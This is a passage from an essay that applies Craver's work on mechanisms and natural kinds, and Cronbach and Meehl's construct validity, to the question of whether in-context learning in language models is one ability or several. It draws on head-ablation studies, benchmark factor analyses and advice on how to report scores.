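The split view relies on a rule that neuroscientists often use without stating it. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, spells it out: if two distinct mechanisms underlie what looked like one kind of thing, there are really two kinds. Applied to memory, the argument goes like this:

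1. Damage can disrupt memory for facts without disrupting memory for skills, and the reverse.
2. If damage can disrupt two things independently, they have distinct mechanisms.
3. Each kind has only one mechanism.
4. So memory for facts and memory for skills are two kinds of memory.

Craver accepts the conclusion but thinks that step 3 is false as a general rule, because the same argument would imply that there is no self. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran concluded that the single self is an illusion from cases in which people's hands respond correctly to things they misperceive or can't recognise. For example, a circle looks up to 30 percent larger when small circles surround it than when large ones do. People who reach for a poker chip in the middle still open their fingers by the right amount, so the illusion doesn't affect the system that guides the hand. A patient known as DF lost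 the ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning, but could still put a letter through a slot. Craver replies that a self could simply be a bundle of separable capacities. A mouse also contains many independent mechanisms, and that is no reason to deny that mice exist.

He avoids this problem by distinguishing entities from activities. An entity such as a mouse or a self normally contains many mechanisms, so finding several is no reason to split it. A mechanism for an activity such as remembering, however, includes only the parts that help explain that activity. In-context learning is an activity too, so a dissociation is stronger evidence for splitting it than for splitting the self.

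Even for activities, Craver thinks that separate mechanisms aren't enough to justify a split. The activities must also differ in their origin and in their context, meaning what triggers them and what role they play. A person's two kidneys can fail independently, for example, but there are not two kinds of blood filtering. The kidney case fits the spare induction heads in ordinary models, which seem to do much the same work. It fits token-copying and concept-copying heads much less well, because random tokens have no meaning for a concept-copying head to copy.

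Step 2 is also doubtful. Craver cites an argument by David Plaut, from 1995, that damage can independently disrupt two categories of memory that share one neural network. Some simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose two parts, a and b, each have an output of 1, and both tasks use both parts:

strength on task 1 = 4a + b

strength on task 2 = a + 4b

Suppose a model answers a task correctly when its strength on that task is at least 3. With parts a and b both intact, its strength is 5 on each of two tasks. Removing a lowers its strength to 1 on task 1 and 4 on task 2, so only task 1 fails. Removing b lowers it to 4 on task 1 and 1 on task 2, so only task 2 fails. Measured by right and wrong answers, this is a perfect double dissociation, even though each part contributes to both tasks.

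Language models may well share parts in this graded way. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, one head had both the highest concept-copying score and the highest FV score. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two tasks rely on a model's parts to different degrees, and weaker evidence that they use separate systems. Measuring probabilities would help distinguish these two cases, because it can reveal losses that don't change accuracy. In the example, the task that seems unharmed has dropped from 5 to 4.

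### Parts that combine and parts that substitute

Two mechanisms that contribute to the same answer can be partners, both of which have to work, or substitutes, either of which is enough. Suppose one works 90 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, independently. Then

accuracy of partners = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

accuracy of substitutes = 1 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.98

If damage halves the first mechanism's success rate to 45 percent, the partners' accuracy also halves, to 36 percent. The substitutes still manage 1 − (0.55 × 0.2), or 89 percent. Removing one mechanism at a time can therefore help to show which relation holds, and in Llama 2 the answer depends on the task:

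| Task | Heads A | Heads B | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat nonsense | Token-copying | Concept-copying | Fails | Little change | Only A does the work |
| Repeat English words | Token-copying | Concept-copying | Little change | Little change | Substitutes |
| Translate | Concept-copying | FV | Large drop | Large drop | Partners |

The single-function view fits the second row, and the cooperating-parts view fits the third. The split view would predict the first and third rows together. Token-copying and concept-copying heads substitute for each other on one kind of list but not on another, so it is probably a mistake to generalize about how "the mechanisms of in-context learning" relate to one another.

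The second row is the least certain. Removing either kind of head would also do little if a third mechanism were repeating the words, so the decisive test is to remove both kinds. The third row has a different weakness. Removing either kind would ruin the translation even if the two kinds did not handle separate parts of the task, as long as each supplied a signal the other needed. The translation swap is some evidence that they do handle separate parts, since it changed the word but not the language.

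These relations can also change during training. Lampinen and colleagues cite studies in which different kinds of in-context learning cooperated and competed within overlapping circuits. The circuits in the small Markov-chain networks competed during training, which suggests that they are substitutes, because one circuit can replace another only if both can perform the same function.

### Whether a common origin makes one ability

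Yin and Steinhardt found that many FV heads start out as induction heads during training, and one could take this as a sign that in-context learning is one ability. Origin does matter on Craver's account. He notes that memory for skills, which even sea slugs have, appeared earlier in evolution than memory for facts and develops earlier in a person's life, and he takes this to support the distinction between the two.

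The development of the heads offers evidence for both one ability and several. Induction heads appear well before FV heads, a difference in timing much like the one Craver mentions. Some FV heads share an origin with induction heads, which suggests a single ability, but others do not, and Şahin and colleagues' model developed FV heads with very little copying to build on.

Shared ancestry is also weak evidence that two mechanisms make one ability. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper both evolved from the forelimb of a common ancestor, but flying and swimming are different abilities. The evidence is weaker still within a language model, because every head starts from random weights and learns from the same objective on the same text, so a criterion of common origin would count everything the model can do as one ability. Origin is more useful for predicting where two mechanisms might still overlap.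 A head that used to copy tokens may continue to do so in some prompts, so it makes sense to check former induction heads for copying before calling them pure FV heads.

### How finely to describe a mechanism

All these tests assume that researchers can tell when two mechanisms are different. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Craver argues that they must rely partly on convention to decide which mechanisms define a kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. He criticizes the theory that a natural kind is a cluster of properties held together by an underlying mechanism. Supporters of that theory would split a kind found to have two mechanisms and merge two kinds found to share one.

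The difficulty is the level of detail. According to the summary in *In Response to Craver* (2016), an essay that defends a version of the theory, Craver thinks that a very abstract description hides real differences, while a very detailed one makes every single mechanism a kind of its own. In-context learning shows how much the choice matters:

| Level of description | Number of kinds |
|---|---|
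| Uses earlier text to predict later text | One |
| Copies something from the text, or represents the task | Two |
| Copies tokens, copies meanings, matches labels, or represents the task | Four |
| The exact weights of each head | 1,024 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 |

All four descriptions are accurate. Craver holds that the right one depends on what people are trying to predict, explain or control. Someone choosing a model to translate contracts can ignore the differences between heads. But someone who wants to stop a model from repeating private data word for word needs to distinguish copying tokens from copying meanings, because removing the token-copying heads might leave the model able to paraphrase the data.

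*In Response to Craver* offers the more objective rule of classifying mechanisms by their effects. Under this rule, two mechanisms with different parts are of the same kind if they do the same thing under the same conditions. This would favour the single-function view, at least for the two ways of predicting new Markov chains. But Craver points out that mechanisms with different parts usually respond differently to interference. For example, cutting a connection that an induction head needs would leave a task vector's circuit working if that circuit didn't use the connection. Whether the two mechanisms have the same effects therefore depends on whether the conditions include interference, as they do for a researcher who removes heads but not for a user who only types prompts.

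The choice is still not arbitrary. The same essay compares classification to colouring grid paper, where many patterns are acceptable as long as nobody colours across a line. In Llama 2, a scheme that grouped repeating nonsense with translating but left out repeating English words would break this rule, because repeating English words is the only one of the three tasks that both kinds of copying head can handle.

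### Whether scores rise and fall together

Psychologists usually count abilities from test scores, without looking at mechanisms. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which set out the nomological account of constructs, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) recommend examining the correlations among many tests, which often suggest a useful way to divide a construct. They don't require tests of the same construct to resemble each other. Physicists use very different methods to measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, but call both results "temperature" because one theory connects them. Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference could likewise measure one thing, if a good theory of in-context learning linked them.

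When two tests that should agree don't, the correlation alone can't show why. Cronbach and Meehl note that the fault could lie in either test or in the idea of the construct. The same uncertainty applies to the disagreement between the two measures of in-context learning. The construct may need splitting, as the split view holds, but the token-loss difference may also just be a poor test, since it doesn't change when a model improves equally on early and late tokens.

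For language models, the usual tool is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. How strongly a test depends on a factor is its loading, and a loading near 1 means that the factor explains almost all the differences between models on that test. The published results disagree about the number of factors:

- Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they call reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The three had different relationships to model size and to training on instructions.
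- Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose work Kearns reviews, found a factor that every benchmark loaded on, with an average loading of 0.81. It accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in scores, and the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75 percent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

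The larger and newer analysis looks like strong evidence for one general ability, and it is tempting to conclude that learning from a prompt is just part of it. But a strong general factor can appear even when the abilities are separate. Suppose each model's scores are

copying score = general quality + copying skill

rule-learning score = general quality + rule-learning skill

and the three quantities on the right are unrelated to each other across models. General quality, which stands for size and amount of training, has a variance of 3, and each skill has a variance of 1. The scores share 3 of their 4 units of variance, so their correlation is 3/4, or 0.75. That is about the average that Ilić and Gignac found, although the two skills here have nothing to do with each other. Among models of equal general quality, the correlation would be zero. This isn't a far-fetched worry, since Kearns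 reports that the comprehension factor in the analysis of 29 models had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

A low correlation can also wrongly suggest that two tests measure different abilities. The token-loss difference settles at about the same value in models of many sizes, and a score that is nearly the same for all models can't correlate strongly with anything. A low correlation between it and few-shot accuracy therefore wouldn't show that the two measure different abilities. Pan and colleagues' scores with random labels have the same problem, because they hardly change with model size.

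None of these analyses was designed to separate what a model learns from its prompt from what it already knows, or to compare kinds of in-context learning, so there is little evidence on whether success at one kind predicts success at another. A better study would use benchmarks such as ICLEval, which score copying and rule learning separately, to test many models of similar size and training. If the two scores still rose and fell together, that would seriously weaken the view that these are separate abilities. If they didn't, even a large average correlation across all models would be weak evidence for a single ability.

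For now the best evidence comes from an experiment on a single model design. Cronbach and Meehl consider it more informative to retest people after a deliberate intervention than after uncontrolled events, and Şahin and colleagues' training method is such an intervention. Discouraging copying made their model far worse at repeating random sequences but hardly changed its average accuracy on tasks that call for a new word. Correlating scores across ordinary models could easily have missed this difference, because developers don't usually train models to be bad at copying.

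### Repeating nonsense and translating from examples

Feucht and colleagues' list tasks include repeating nonsense words and translating French words into English. In both, the model has to work out from the first few entries of the second list what to do with the rest.

When a model repeats nonsense, the whole answer comes from the prompt, because training can't have supplied it. To translate "neige" as "snow", the model relies on its weights for the answer, and the prompt only shows which word to translate and into which language. People who think of in-context learning as picking up new information will consider repeating nonsense the better example, while those who think of it as working out what the user wants will prefer translation.

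They also meet most of Craver's conditions for a split. In Llama 2, the heads that matter for one task hardly matter for the other. The tasks occur in different contexts, one with meaningless text and the other with meaningful text. They also differ somewhat in origin, because models learn to copy tokens early in training, well before FV heads appear. For Cronbach and Meehl, the best construct is the one that supports the most inferences most directly. A score for repeating nonsense would be much more useful than a translation score for predicting whether a model can reproduce a serial number or a password.

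The split is clear in the two Llama models but blurred in OLMo 2 and Pythia, where removing the heads for one task also harmed the other. Psychologists can usually assume that people have roughly the same brain parts, but language models differ in architecture and training, so the number of abilities may differ between them too. Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in the strength of function vector heads as models grew. Adding a function vector to a shuffled prompt restored most of the lost accuracy in nearly all their models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. Two models may therefore reach the same few-shot accuracy in different ways.

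Translation is another complication because it needs two types of head. Applied strictly, the rule that each kind has one mechanism would split translation into an ability to carry over meanings and an ability to choose a language. Craver suggests that when a system has two necessary parts and neither does anything intelligible alone, the lack of two recognisable activities may outweigh the fact that the parts can fail separately. The translation heads don't fit his case exactly, because patching each type has its own recognisable effect. But neither type produces a translation alone, and users don't ask a model for a meaning apart from any language. For someone who wants to know what a model can do, translating from examples is one ability with parts that work together, though a researcher studying how models represent meaning has good reason to separate the two.

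So the split view better describes the contrast between the tasks, and the cooperating-parts view describes what happens inside one of them. The single-function view is best supported by a third task, repeating English words. All three views require someone to choose the tasks first, which is the strongest argument for the label view. But whoever chooses the tasks can't also choose which heads those tasks share.

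### How to report a score

The four views lead to different advice for someone who tests a model and publishes the result. Take two invented models:

| | Repeating nonsense | Translating from examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 50 | 72.5 |
| Model B | 60 | 85 | 72.5 |

On the split view, the average is worthless and the two scores need separate names. Cronbach and Meehl insist that anyone who splits a construct after looking at the data must collect new data to test the split, since otherwise the theory may only fit the peculiarities of the first sample. For language models, this would mean finding the split in some model families and testing it in others.

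The single-function view allows one overall score if the tasks fairly represent the uses people have in mind. But the score should be reported with the test conditions. A model that can reach the same answer in two ways may do well in one prompt format and badly in another that blocks one of those ways. Testing the same task in several formats, and with words that can't have been in the training data, would show how much the score depends on a single way of reaching the answer.

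If the parts cooperate, an overall score for a task makes sense but doesn't show what went wrong. In a classification task, accuracy is the share of answers that come from the label set times the share of those that are right. A model that answers with a label 90 percent of the time and picks the right one in half of those cases has an accuracy of 45 percent. So does a model that answers with a label half the time and is right in 90 percent of those cases. A clearer instruction about the format could fix most of the second model's errors but would do little for the first. The Relative Movement Test, an aptitude test for the US Navy, had a similar problem because it turned out to require both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. A low score could have come from a lack of either, so testers would need to measure each ability as well.

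Anyone who takes the label view should name the measurement and its purpose instead of publishing "the in-context learning score". Otherwise, researchers may disagree because they use the same term differently. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't. Much of the disagreement over induction heads arose in the same way, because some researchers used "in-context learning" for few-shot accuracy and others for the token-loss difference.

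Whichever view is right, a report of a few-shot score should include the score without demonstrations, because the demonstrations may have added very little. Cronbach and Meehl describe a way to calculate how much of the variation in a test's scores is irrelevant to what it is supposed to measure. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity has a correlation of 0.4 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.4², or 16 percent, of the reliable variation in the creativity test has nothing to do with creativity. Similarly, if learning from demonstrations were defined as independent of what the model could already do, and few-shot scores had a correlation of 0.9 across models with scores on the same queries without demonstrations, then at least 81 percent of the variation in few-shot scores would be irrelevant to that learning. One can dispute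 this definition, since models that know more may also learn better, but a report that rejects it should give its own.

They also ask anyone who publishes a test to state their proposed interpretation, the evidence for it, and how well they think that evidence supports it. Someone publishing model A's translation score, for example, might write that the model translated 50 percent of 200 common French nouns into English after ten demonstrations, and 15 percent without any. They could add that this is good evidence that the model can identify this task from a list of pairs, but no evidence that it could learn a language it had never encountered.
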